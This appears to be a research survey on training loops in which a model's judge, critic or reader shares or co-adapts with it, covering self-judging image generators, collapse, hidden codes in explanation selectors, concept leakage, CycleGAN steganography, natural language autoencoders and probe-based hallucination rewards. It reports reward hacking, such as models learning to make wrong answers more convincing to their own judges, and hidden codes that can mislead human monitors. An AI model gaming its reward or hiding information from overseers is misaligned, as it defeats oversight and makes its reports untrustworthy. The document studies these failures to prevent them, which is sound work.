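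Three human raters also noticed the difference when they compared pairs of pictures for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made each one. Leaving out ties, they found the original model's picture more faithful to the prompt in 68% of judgements against the frozen-judge model and 74% against the shared-judge model. They had no clear preference on visual quality. They complained most often about a wrong action or pose, and much less often about wrong objects.

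The denoising runs serve as a control for two other possible causes of the losses, a general effect of training a model on its own scores and the pictures becoming too alike. These runs trained the same adapters in the same way and lost more diversity, but GenEval scores hardly changed and sharing the weights made no measurable difference. Shared weights and lost diversity are therefore not enough to produce capture. However, the control's own score rose by only about 0.2, compared with 3.8 for the shared semantic judge, so it doesn't show what would happen if training optimized a denoising reward much more strongly.

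### Showing that the judge itself changed

A larger loss with a shared judge could still come from chance or from more successful exploiting. To compare the runs, Chen and Pan calculated a divergence for each seed:

D = (change in own score)/σ_own − (change in panel score)/σ_panel

where each σ is the standard deviation of that score on the original model's pictures. D ranged from 1.93 to 2.99 with the frozen semantic judge and from 4.85 to 6.51 with the shared one. If sharing made no difference, the chance that all five shared values would exceed all five frozen values is 1 in 252.

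This still doesn't prove that the judge got worse, because a judge that added the same bonus to every picture would also raise D. The experimenters therefore built a fixed test set before training, with 300 prompts that each had one latent that satisfied the prompt and one that did not. The judge scored these same latents at every checkpoint. The frozen judge's AUC stayed at 0.812 because its weights did not change. The shared judge's AUC fell to a median of 0.630, with every seed between 0.610 and 0.669. At the median, it had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. It did worst on near misses, where its AUC was 0.585.

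Freezing the judge protects its ability to rank pictures, but much of the damage remains, and how much depends on the measure. On GenEval, the loss was 7.6 points with a frozen judge and 9.4 with a shared one. The 1.8-point difference is not much larger than the seed-to-seed uncertainty of about 1 point typical of the study's trained models. In a separate set of runs, scores from the outside panel fell by 0.58 with a frozen judge and 1.19 with a shared one, so about half of the loss remained even though the judge did not change.

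### A frozen judge goes stale

Chen and Pan also checked whether the frozen semantic judge stayed useful as the generator changed. They took new pictures from each checkpoint and compared the judge's ranking of them with the panel's, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over the run. The generator's drift, measured as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, had reached 3.5 by the end.

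The same judge's AUC on the fixed test set did not change, so a test set made from old examples cannot show that a judge has gone stale. Some of the fall in correlation may have occurred simply because training raises the judge's scores. Once most pictures score highly, the remaining differences may have little to do with quality.

To counter this, the experimenters tried refreshing the judge over five rounds of 2,000 steps, with three seeds. After each round, they updated the judge on pictures from the current generator, using the judge's own answers as labels, and then froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each refresh, but its peak fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth.

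The judge's own labels gave it no new information about its mistakes, unlike the true outcomes that a critic can be refitted on. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly warns that when an evaluator learns alongside a policy, updating the evaluator helps with drift, but the two can still settle into a new form of reward hacking.

### Repairing the loop

Chen and Pan's proposed fix is to freeze the judge after a warm-up. For the first 250 steps, the judge uses the shared weights as they update. The system then saves a copy of those weights, and the judge uses this fixed copy to provide the reward for the rest of training while the generator continues to learn.

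They compared this with three other ways of supplying the judge's weights. One was a slowly moving average of the live weights, like the target networks used in reinforcement learning. The second column below shows how much higher the divergence D was than with a frozen judge.

| Judge's weights | Extra divergence | Loss of AUC on the fixed test set | Change in panel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 3.42 | 0.18 | −1.19 |
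| Slowly moving average | 1.96 | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Live for 250 steps, then locked | 0.37 | 0.056 | −0.54 |
| Frozen from the start | −0.01 | 0 | −0.58 |

The moving average helped only partly, because it still follows the live weights. Locking removed 89% of the extra divergence. The warm-up is meant to let the judge adapt to the generator's early changes, but these results offer little support for it, because the panel scores for the locked and frozen judges overlap across seeds and the warm-up somewhat reduces ranking ability.

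Neither method brought the panel's loss down to 0.17, the limit the experimenters attributed to noise. To reduce the remaining exploitation, they added a small number of scores from the outside panel. These scores take more work to get because the system has to render each picture first, so the experimenters next had to decide where to use them.

The live judge no longer sets the reward after the lock, but it can still serve as a warning signal. For each picture the system computes

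h_i = R(z_i, x; live) − R(z_i, x; locked)

When the judge is locked, h is zero for every picture. A large positive h later means that the live judge now scores that picture higher than the locked judge does. The system keeps a running average of h² and compares it with the values from the last 200 steps. When the average is unusually high, the system renders the three pictures with the largest h, out of 12, and sends them to the panel. Covering 1/16 of all pictures requires doing this on one step in four (1/4 × 3/12 = 1/16), and covering 1/32 requires one step in eight.

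The panel and the judge use different scales, so the system finds where a panel score ranks among the original model's pictures and converts that rank to the matching value of a normal distribution. A median picture gets 0, and one at the 84th percentile gets about 1. This value replaces the judge's score for the three selected pictures. For the other nine, the system adds a correction, b₀ + b₁h, to the locked judge's score. It fits this correction to past differences between the panel and the judge. The fitted b₁ was negative, so pictures the live judge had come to overrate received less reward. On steps without panel scores, all 12 pictures keep the locked judge's score.

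The repair also makes the locked judge harder to exploit. Without rendering the picture, the judge scores its latent at four noise levels, from none to 75%, and adds up the scores, so the picture has to match its prompt at several noise levels to score well.

A KL penalty was a weaker alternative. The experimenters tried seven settings from 0 to 1, and no run both kept the panel's loss within 0.17 and raised the model's own score as much as the locked judge with outside scores at 1/16 coverage. Weak penalties allowed exploiting, and penalties strong enough to suppress it also suppressed learning. All of these runs used a shared judge, so they don't show how well a KL penalty would work with a locked one.

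### Results at 1/16 and 1/32 coverage

Chen and Pan tested the full repair on Scale-RAE and Show-o2, a smaller generator with a different design. For comparison, they trained both models with a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judging every picture. Each cell gives the GenEval score followed by the DPG-Bench score, both out of 100.

| Training | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 76.9 | 73.0 / 85.0 |
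| Locked judge, no outside scores | 44.9 / 74.5 | 69.4 / 82.1 |
| Separate judge on every picture | 56.0 / 79.0 | 76.8 / 85.9 |
| Full repair, 1/32 coverage | 57.5 / 80.1 | 77.4 / 86.1 |
| Full repair, 1/16 coverage | 60.2 / 81.3 | 79.2 / 86.5 |

At 1/16 coverage, the repair beat the separate judge on both benchmarks and both models, and all four 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. At 1/32, it was ahead in all four comparisons, but three of the intervals included zero, so the evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the repair is not much worse than judging every picture. On Scale-RAE, a training step took 2.9 seconds with the repair at 1/16 coverage and 10.4 seconds with the separate judge.

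The extra noise levels contributed more than the placement of the outside scores. At 1/16 coverage on Scale-RAE, a locked judge with outside scores but no extra noise levels reached 54.4 on GenEval. Adding the noise levels raised this to 58.5, and using h to place the scores and correct the others raised it further to 60.2. Placement mattered more when there were fewer outside scores, adding 3.4 points at 1/64 coverage.

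More outside scoring did not always improve results. When the panel alone scored every picture, the GenEval score reached only 51.5, which suggests that the generator had begun to over-optimise the panel's scores.

### How far this carries over to language models

A generator can rewrite its own judge whenever the judge uses weights that training changes, so this can also happen in a language model that grades its own answers. Locking the judge would work the same way there, and h would still need only two scores for the same output. The noise levels depend on how image generators work, so for language models Chen and Pan suggest scoring unfinished text instead. They tested the repair only on two fairly small image generators, so its benefits for language models are unknown.

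Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) report the closest language-model result in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained the model Command R7B to follow instructions, with the same model checking each answer against a list of requirements. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 steps. They attribute the drop to the judge increasingly saying "yes" whether or not an answer met the requirement. When they used the initial model as a fixed judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost unchanged from the start.

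This is consistent with generator updates changing the judge, but the comparison is less controlled than the one on Scale-RAE because the runs had different lengths. Dash and colleagues also describe training the generator and the judge jointly on the judge's own reward, which could encourage leniency more directly than a side effect of generator updates. They made self-judging more stable with labelled examples, recent answers from the model and a penalty on "yes" verdicts for failed answers. This raised the IFEval score to 77.0%, but those runs lasted only 100 steps, too short to rule out a later collapse. Training with a separate, much larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, brought the score to 84.0% after 200 steps.

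Exploiting is easier to demonstrate in language models. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. On a smaller sample, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterwards. Because the copy was frozen, the wrong answers must have become more convincing. Judges from two other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers given after training. The experiment kept accuracy low by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller when it could.

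Changing the judge's task helped more than changing its weights. When Zhou required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the model's, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the smallest judge did worse when it had to write its own solution first.

Some experiments favour a live scorer over a frozen one. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded language models for self-certainty, which measures how far a model's next-word probabilities are from uniform. When a frozen base model supplied this score, the trained model learned within about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. When the live model supplied the score, training remained stable.

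That stability did not hold in later work with other models. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, live self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to zero. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning* (2026) reports that on programming problems, training on self-certainty made a model more confident in correct and incorrect solutions alike, so its confidence was less useful for telling them apart. Self-certainty is closer to the denoising reward than to the semantic judge, because it measures a model's confidence, not whether an output meets a request. The mild results of the denoising control therefore don't show that confidence is a safe reward for language models.

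## When generator and reader are trained to agree

A loss that rewards two networks for agreeing can lead them to develop a hidden code, like the comma that marked correct answers in the earlier example. It can also lead them to a trivial solution in which every output is the same, so they always agree.

### Collapse to a constant

Self-predictive learning trains an image network without labels. The developer makes two altered versions of a picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network so that its output for one version predicts its output for the other. The developer hopes the network will encode what the versions have in common, such as the object they show. But the network can also reduce the squared error ‖c − c‖² to zero by outputting the same vector c for every picture, which researchers call representational collapse.

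Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, studied a simple remedy. In their method, SimSiam, an encoder turns the two versions into vectors z₁ and z₂, and a small predictor network turns these into predictions p₁ and p₂. The loss is

L = ½D(p₁, stopgrad(z₂)) + ½D(p₂, stopgrad(z₁))

where D is the negative cosine similarity, so the lowest possible loss is −1. With the stop-gradient on the targets, a linear classifier fitted to the finished encoder's outputs reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Without it, the loss soon fell to −1, the outputs became constant and accuracy was 0.1%, the level of guessing.

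A one-number version shows what the stop-gradient changes. Let the encoder multiply its input by θ and the predictor multiply the result by w, and use the squared error (wθx₁ − θx₂)². Suppose that x₁² and x₂² both average 1 and that x₁x₂ averages 0.8. The slope of the average loss with respect to θ is then

- without the stop-gradient: 2θ(w² − 1.6w + 1)
- with the stop-gradient: 2θw(w − 0.8)

The first bracket is never below 0.36, so training without the stop-gradient always shrinks θ towards zero, where every output is the same. With the stop-gradient, this pull vanishes at w = 0.8, the best possible predictor, and reverses if w is between 0 and 0.8. Leaving out the predictor amounts to setting w = 1. The stop-gradient then only halves the pull towards zero, which is consistent with the 0.1% accuracy Chen and He measured when they removed SimSiam's predictor. The constant solution still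 has zero loss in all these cases, but training with the stop-gradient doesn't always move towards it.

*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) introduced BYOL, an earlier method that takes its targets from a slowly moving average of the encoder, much like target networks in reinforcement learning. In initial experiments, removing the average cut accuracy to 0.3%. BYOL's developers later found that the average was unnecessary if the predictor stayed close to optimal, and they reached 66.9% without it by raising the predictor's learning rate tenfold. They suggest that the moving average helps by giving the predictor time to keep up.

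A stop-gradient does not always prevent collapse. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) reports that small networks trained on large datasets are still likely to collapse. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) explain such results with the ratio of a driving force, which comes from the data and the predictor, to a decay effect. Near the constant solution, each direction in the network's output can grow only if the driving force is stronger than the decay. The moving average, the predictor's scale and the share of the input that developers hide all change this ratio. The theory covers early training, and its predicted boundary between collapse and learning matched more than 800 configurations of a model for tabular data.

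### Freezing a critic along one path

Training can also satisfy a comparison without improving the output if it can change the network that makes the comparison. *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests* (Pekar, Benny and Wolf, 2020) addresses this problem in a system that solves matrix puzzles. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of images that follow rules along the rows and columns, with the last image missing. The system has to draw that image without seeing the possible answers.

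One set of networks encodes the images and the relations between them, and the generator uses these encodings to determine what to draw. The same networks also serve as a critic by encoding the third row and column with the drawn image in place. The loss pulls this encoding towards the one for the correct answer and away from those for seven wrong answers.

The researchers froze the networks wherever they act as critic, so that this loss would change the drawings instead of the critic. The gradient still passes through the critic to the drawn image and on to the generator. The same networks keep learning through the path that produces the drawing and from a separate task of recognising correct answers, so the critic still changes during training. The loss can't directly adjust how the critic scores a drawing, but it could still do so indirectly through the shared weights.

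To test the drawings, the researchers had three separate recognition networks choose between each drawing and the seven wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which each network chose the image in the first column.

| Image offered | WReN | LEN | MRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 76.9 | 79.6 | 93.3 |
| Drawing, critic frozen | 58.7 | 60.1 | 65.4 |
| Drawing, critic not frozen | 40.3 | 44.8 | 44.6 |
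| Random image from the generator | 22.3 | 29.6 | 21.5 |

Of the nine changes that Pekar and colleagues tried, unfreezing the critic lowered accuracy the most. Even a plain comparison of pixels, which scored between 46.0% and 48.1%, did better than the unfrozen critic.

### Selected words as a code

Some explanation methods train a selector to pick a few words or pixels as the reason for a prediction. A predictor then sees only that selection and has to name the class. Joint training maximises

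E[log q(y | selection) − λ · (number of items selected)]

where q is the probability that the predictor gives the correct label y.

Suppose half of all film reviews read "The film was great" and the other half "The film was dull". An honest selector picks the last word, so the predictor can identify the sentiment with a penalty of λ per review. But the selector reads the whole review, so it can also work out the sentiment itself, then pick "The" for positive reviews and nothing for negative ones. The predictor learns that any visible word means "positive". This code is just as accurate and its average penalty is only λ/2, so joint training favors it over the honest explanation.

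*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. If the input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best joint solution selects at most one feature per example. On images of handwritten digits, the existing method L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, because the predictor could infer the selector's classification of the digit from the pixel's position.

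Their own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections:

- predictor: maximise E[log q(y | random selection)]
- selector: maximise E[log q(y | its own selection) − λ · (number of items selected)]

Each feature has a 50% chance of being visible to the predictor, whatever the input, so the pattern of visible features carries no information about the label. At its best, the predictor learns the true probability of each label given the visible features. In the film example, it gives both labels a probability of ½ when only "The" or nothing is visible, for a log score of −0.69. When "great" or "dull" is visible, the score is 0. If λ is below 0.69, the selector now does best by picking the informative word. Developers can train the two components side by side or finish the predictor first, with similar results.

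Jethani and colleagues also trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random selections and used it only for testing. On the digits, a model that saw the whole image had an accuracy of 97.8%, and they chose the sparsest setting of each method that stayed within 5% of that.

| Method | How the predictor learned | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Jointly | 96.0% | 11.4% |
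| INVASE | Jointly | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Jointly | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | On random selections | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X is the fairest comparison because it uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the predictor jointly. Some gaps in the table have causes other than a code. INVASE, for instance, seemed to optimise poorly and picked nearly the same pixels for every digit.

Joint training can also hide part of the reasoning. In three artificial datasets, one feature determined which of the others affected the label. A jointly trained selector can apply that rule and signal the outcome through the group of features it picks, without selecting the deciding feature. The joint methods selected the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it. But on one of these datasets, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for BASE-X.

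Two radiologists also ranked REAL-X's explanations best on average. They compared the four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the runner-up, BASE-X, had 2.29.

A new evaluator trained on the selector's own choices doesn't expose a code, because it can learn the code too. ROAR, an earlier test, has this weakness. Training the evaluator on random selections avoids the problem, but it doesn't stop the selector from selecting one-sided evidence. The selector can show only the positive words from a mixed review, and even a predictor that hasn't learned the code will then classify the review as positive.

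### Leakage through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as whether a bird has red wings, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. Users can check the concepts and correct them. The model leaks if its concept values carry information about the species that the concept labels don't contain. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes three ways to train such a model:

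| Training | Concept predictor learns from | Label predictor learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concepts |
| Sequential | Concept labels | Outputs of the finished concept predictor |
| Joint | Concept labels and species labels | Current outputs of the concept predictor |

Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. Suppose that two equally common species both have red wings and that this is the only concept. The true concept is the same for both species, so a label predictor that uses only the true concept can't get its loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. But joint training can make the concept predictor output 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other. Both values count as "red wings", so the concept predictor still appears perfectly accurate, while the label predictor uses the difference to identify the species and brings its loss close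 to zero.

The average concept loss in this example is 0.16, so leaking lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 4.2. A larger λ makes the code fainter but doesn't remove it. With outputs of 0.99 and 0.98, the concept loss is 0.015, and leaking still lowers the total loss until λ reaches about 46.

Sequential training stops the species labels from shaping the concept predictor. The concept predictor's outputs may still differ between species, perhaps because one species has duller wings, and the label predictor can learn to use that difference. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage weakens but does not disappear when concept values can only be 0 or 1. With independent training, the label predictor isn't trained on the concept predictor's decimal outputs, so it can't learn what they mean. For this reason, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based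 Models* (2026) uses an independently trained model as its minimal-leakage baseline.

Separation can reduce accuracy. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), joint training often classifies best, while independent training tends to do worse because the label predictor learns from perfect concepts and then has to work with noisy ones. Measured differences are less consistent, and *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports slightly higher accuracy for independent training (70.38%) than for sequential training (69.87%) on CUB, a standard set of bird photographs.

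In the same paper, an ordinary joint model with 16 concepts reached 65.84% accuracy, while one whose 16 concepts also had to serve larger sets of concepts reached 63.24%. The paper attributes the gap to the ordinary model's freedom to distort its concepts. But a version that finished training the concept predictor before the label predictors reached 72.09% with 16 concepts, so blocking the label gradient doesn't always lower accuracy.

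*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels across the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled concepts contain no information about an image or its class, so accuracy above chance (10% on a dataset with ten classes) would mean that class information gets through the concept layer in some other way. The paper's model showed no sign of leakage.

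*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites work in which jointly trained models still leaked significantly after researchers had made the concepts statistically independent of each other. Detecting the concepts accurately may help more. In the jointly trained models of *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), poorly detected concepts leaked more information about the task, although this is only a correlation. Another proposal adds unlabelled concepts to the bottleneck, on the theory that models leak because the named concepts can't carry all the information the task needs.

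### Hidden signals in CycleGAN's maps

An image translator called CycleGAN had shown the effect of too little room several years earlier. It trains one network, F, to turn aerial photographs into maps and another, G, to turn maps into photographs. Discriminators check that the results look real, and a further loss rewards both networks for recovering the original:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y a map. A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so many photographs fit the same map and G should not be able to recover the right one.

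Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that reconstructed photographs often contained details that seemed to be missing from the map. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. F, the network that turned photographs into maps, had encoded the details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern.

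Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and JPEG compression destroyed it. Smooth noise, which alters the visible map but not the fine pattern, had little effect. G's reconstruction therefore depended mostly on a signal that people can't see.

Chu and colleagues could also make G produce a photograph of their choice by changing almost any map imperceptibly. The change needed shrank as training went on, which suggests that both F and G were adapting to the hidden signal. The researchers suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, much like the unlabelled concepts in a bottleneck.

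### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has a similar structure, with English text in place of the map. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at the AI company Anthropic. A verbaliser describes an activation vector h from a language model in words, and a reconstructor, AR, tries to recover h from the description z alone. Both learn to reduce the error ‖h − AR(z)‖². The paper reports the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains.

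The language model under study stays frozen, so training can't change its activations to make them easier to describe. The verbaliser, which describes the activations in text, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds them from that text, both start as copies of that model and are then trained. Within a training step, the reconstructor acts as a fixed scorer, and the verbaliser learns from the reconstruction error by policy gradient, so no gradient passes between them. But the reconstructor also updates on the same descriptions, so over many steps the two can still develop a private code.

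Two measures discourage such codes. Before joint training, the researchers fine-tune both components on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. During it, a KL penalty limits how far the verbaliser's writing drifts. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though reconstruction improved.

To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, whereas JPEG compression made CycleGAN's much worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think much stronger optimisation would probably produce a code eventually.

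A good reconstruction score can't rule this out. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves it by relabelling. Let π be any reversible way of rewriting descriptions, such as swapping the words "honest" and "deceptive" throughout. If the new reconstructor undoes the swap before it reads, then

AR′(π(z)) = AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z)

The score is the same, but a person now reads the opposite of what the description said before.

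Denamganaï tested whether a verbaliser and its reconstructor had developed private conventions by using a new reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. For an NLA trained on Qwen2.5-7B, the new reconstructor did no worse than the original at picking out true accounts of a conversation. For one trained on Gemma-3-12B, the original did better when the accounts were shown word for word, so it and the verbaliser had developed some private conventions.

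The larger problem was that the descriptions contained too little correct detail. In the main test, a language model had to rank a true account of a conversation above false ones that differed in one or two claims. A score of 0% meant the model did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. The model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the NLA's descriptions, and between 92% and 100% when it read the conversation itself.

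False descriptions can support good reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced Claude's summaries with deliberately false ones before training an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B. The finished NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This is partly because the false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps reconstruction a great deal. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims also fell during joint training, from 21% to 7.6%. Anthropic's NLA for a much larger model was more accurate, with 64% of its claims about general themes supported by the text.

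Longer training doesn't necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that all their measures of usefulness rose during the first 100 training steps. Some, including how often the descriptions revealed the method behind a mathematical answer, then declined while reconstruction kept improving. They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, as judged by a separate language model. Doing this over a whole run made the descriptions vague and hedged, but doing it only for 50 steps at the end substantially improved accuracy.

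A trained NLA can also stay fixed while the model it reads changes slightly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs trained on an original model explain almost as much of the variance in lightly fine-tuned versions of it.

### Joint training that makes a model easier to read

Joint training can also improve a probe, as Obeso, Arditi and colleagues showed in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). To detect invented names, dates and citations as a language model writes, they used a linear probe near the model's last layer to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invention. In a second version, they also trained small adapters in all the layers before the probe, so that the activations could change to make inventions easier to detect.

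The loss combines two parts:

L = (1 − λ)L_probe + λL_reg

L_probe measures the probe's errors on labelled text, and L_reg limits changes to the model's behaviour, for example by penalising KL divergence from the original model. A language model with web search labelled the text by checking each name or date. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, so the labels contain some noise.

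| Model | AUC, probe only | AUC, probe and adapters | Inventions found, probe only | Inventions found, probe and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5% | 72.3% |

The last two columns use a threshold at which the probe wrongly flags 10% of genuine items.

Training did not encourage evasion here, because the loss rewards correct scores rather than low ones, so hiding a fabrication from the probe would raise the loss. The text and its labels were also fixed before training, so the model could not lower the loss by writing something else. The adapters and the probe may well develop an encoding that only they share, but this is harmless if people rely only on the probe's output and check it against new labelled text.

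The adapters affect what the model writes because they sit in the same layers that produce its text. Without a penalty, the model's behaviour changed substantially. With a KL penalty and λ = 0.5, the smaller model's KL divergence from the original was only 0.0046, and the AUC was still 0.890.

The adapters add computation that can help judge the text, so the higher AUC doesn't prove that the model's knowledge of what it had made up became easier to read. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe and adapters to check text by another model, the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the first model's own text. The detector can therefore work without access to the activations of the model that wrote the text.

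## Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model

Since a probe can judge text that another model wrote, developers don't have to attach it to the model they are training. They can save a frozen copy of the model before training starts and attach the probe to that. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The trained model writes several texts.
2. The frozen copy reads each text.
3. The probe scores the frozen copy's activations.
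4. A policy gradient makes high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It updates only the trained model.

Let θ₀ be the frozen copy's weights and θ the trained model's. The reward for a text x is

r(x) = g(h_θ₀(x))

and training tries to raise its average, Σ p_θ(x) r(x). The weights θ appear only in the probability p_θ(x), so the average can rise only if the model writes different texts. Suppose the model has two ways of correcting a false claim, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, and uses each half the time. Its average reward is 0.55. Using the better correction 80% of the time raises this to 0.76, but a change in the model's activations that leaves both probabilities at one half earns nothing.

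If the probe reads activations from the model being trained, the same text could score differently after each update. A frozen copy prevents this, but it requires holding a second model in memory and running it on every text.

The design resembles ordinary training with a reward model, which is usually a separate language model with a small scoring layer on its last activations. Developers fine-tune a reward model to score text, but they leave the frozen copy's weights unchanged and train only the probe on labels.

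### Four probes for false claims

Prasad and colleagues tried the design at Goodfire in February 2026. Their work was an early example of "intentional design", Goodfire's wider programme of using interpretability to guide training. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, in Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3-12B-IT. The prompts came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions by Obeso and colleagues that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history.

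To get labels, the researchers had Gemma answer the questions and used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to pick out every checkable claim. Gemini then checked each claim twice with a web search. Of almost 5 million claims, 65.5% had support and 22.9% did not, while the rest were unclear or got conflicting verdicts. Gemma then maintained, corrected or retracted each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Corrections fixed the error 14.7% of the time, while retractions, which only have to withdraw the false claim, succeeded 69.4% of the time.

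The researchers fitted four probes to these labels, using the original Gemma's activations:

| Probe | What it predicts | Layers it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 20 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is a hallucination | 20 and 30 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the claim | 20 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right claim | 20 and 30 |

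These probes are more complex than a linear probe. They use attention to combine activations from many tokens, and the localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer. The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini had marked out. A linear probe by Obeso and colleagues had reached 0.84 on the older Gemma-2-9B, although the models and labels differ too much for a close comparison.

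During training, the current model answered questions and the frozen copy read the answers. The localisation probe divided them into claims, and the classification probe flagged those it scored at 0.7 or higher. In a separate context, the current model then wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. The frozen copy read these responses, and the correction or retraction probe scored them. In one example, the finished model had credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, and its response corrected the number to seven.

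### The reward

In outline, the reward for a response is a product:

reward = legibility × substance × probe score

The frozen copy also judges legibility and substance, but it does this by generating text, as an ordinary chatbot would. A response gets no reward if it is vague, mentions the fact-checking set-up or doesn't do what it announced, and it loses 0.2 if it is unreadable or too long. These rules make the probes harder to exploit, because gibberish gets no reward even if its probe score is high.

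Retractions are easier than corrections, so the researchers limited their reward to

0.65 × (probe score − m)

with the bracket kept between 0.1 and 0.95. After each round, m changes by 0.2(q − 0.4), where q is the share of retractions, so retracting pays less whenever it exceeds 40%. The model did go through a phase of heavy retraction. After 60 steps it correctly retracted 50% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught and fixed under 3%. By the end it retracted 36% and fixed 17%, compared with 13% and 4% before training.

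Training lasted 360 steps, with 32,768 responses per step and a weak KL penalty. The researchers replaced the penalty's reference model with the current model every 192 steps, so the penalty did not keep Gemma close to its original behaviour for the whole run.

The correction and retraction probes were trained only on responses to unsupported claims, and the reward rules gave nothing for standing by a true claim. As a result, Gemma learned to treat almost every flag as correct. Before training, it stood by 37% of the true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake, but afterwards it stood by only 0.1%. The harm was limited because the monitor made only about 1.3 such mistakes per answer, compared with nearly ten hallucinations caught.

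### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their method removes 58% of hallucinations when the trained model is used with its probes. On 999 test questions, the untrained model averaged 17.5 hallucinations per answer, as counted by Gemini. Without the probes, the trained model averaged 15.8, a reduction of 10%.

With monitoring, the system inserts the model's response into the answer as soon as the probes flag a claim, and the model continues writing from there. This lowered the average to 9.6 hallucinations per answer, another 35 points of the reduction. An early correction can stop later claims from building on the same mistake, and it may also make the model more careful. The last 13 points are hallucinations that the inserted responses directly fixed or retracted, minus the true claims they spoiled, which left about 7.4 hallucinations per answer.

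The table compares this with simpler set-ups. All figures are percentages of the untrained model's hallucinations.

| Set-up | Model itself | Corrections in context | Direct fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with monitoring | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Trained model, responses kept out of the answer | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained model, responses inserted | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
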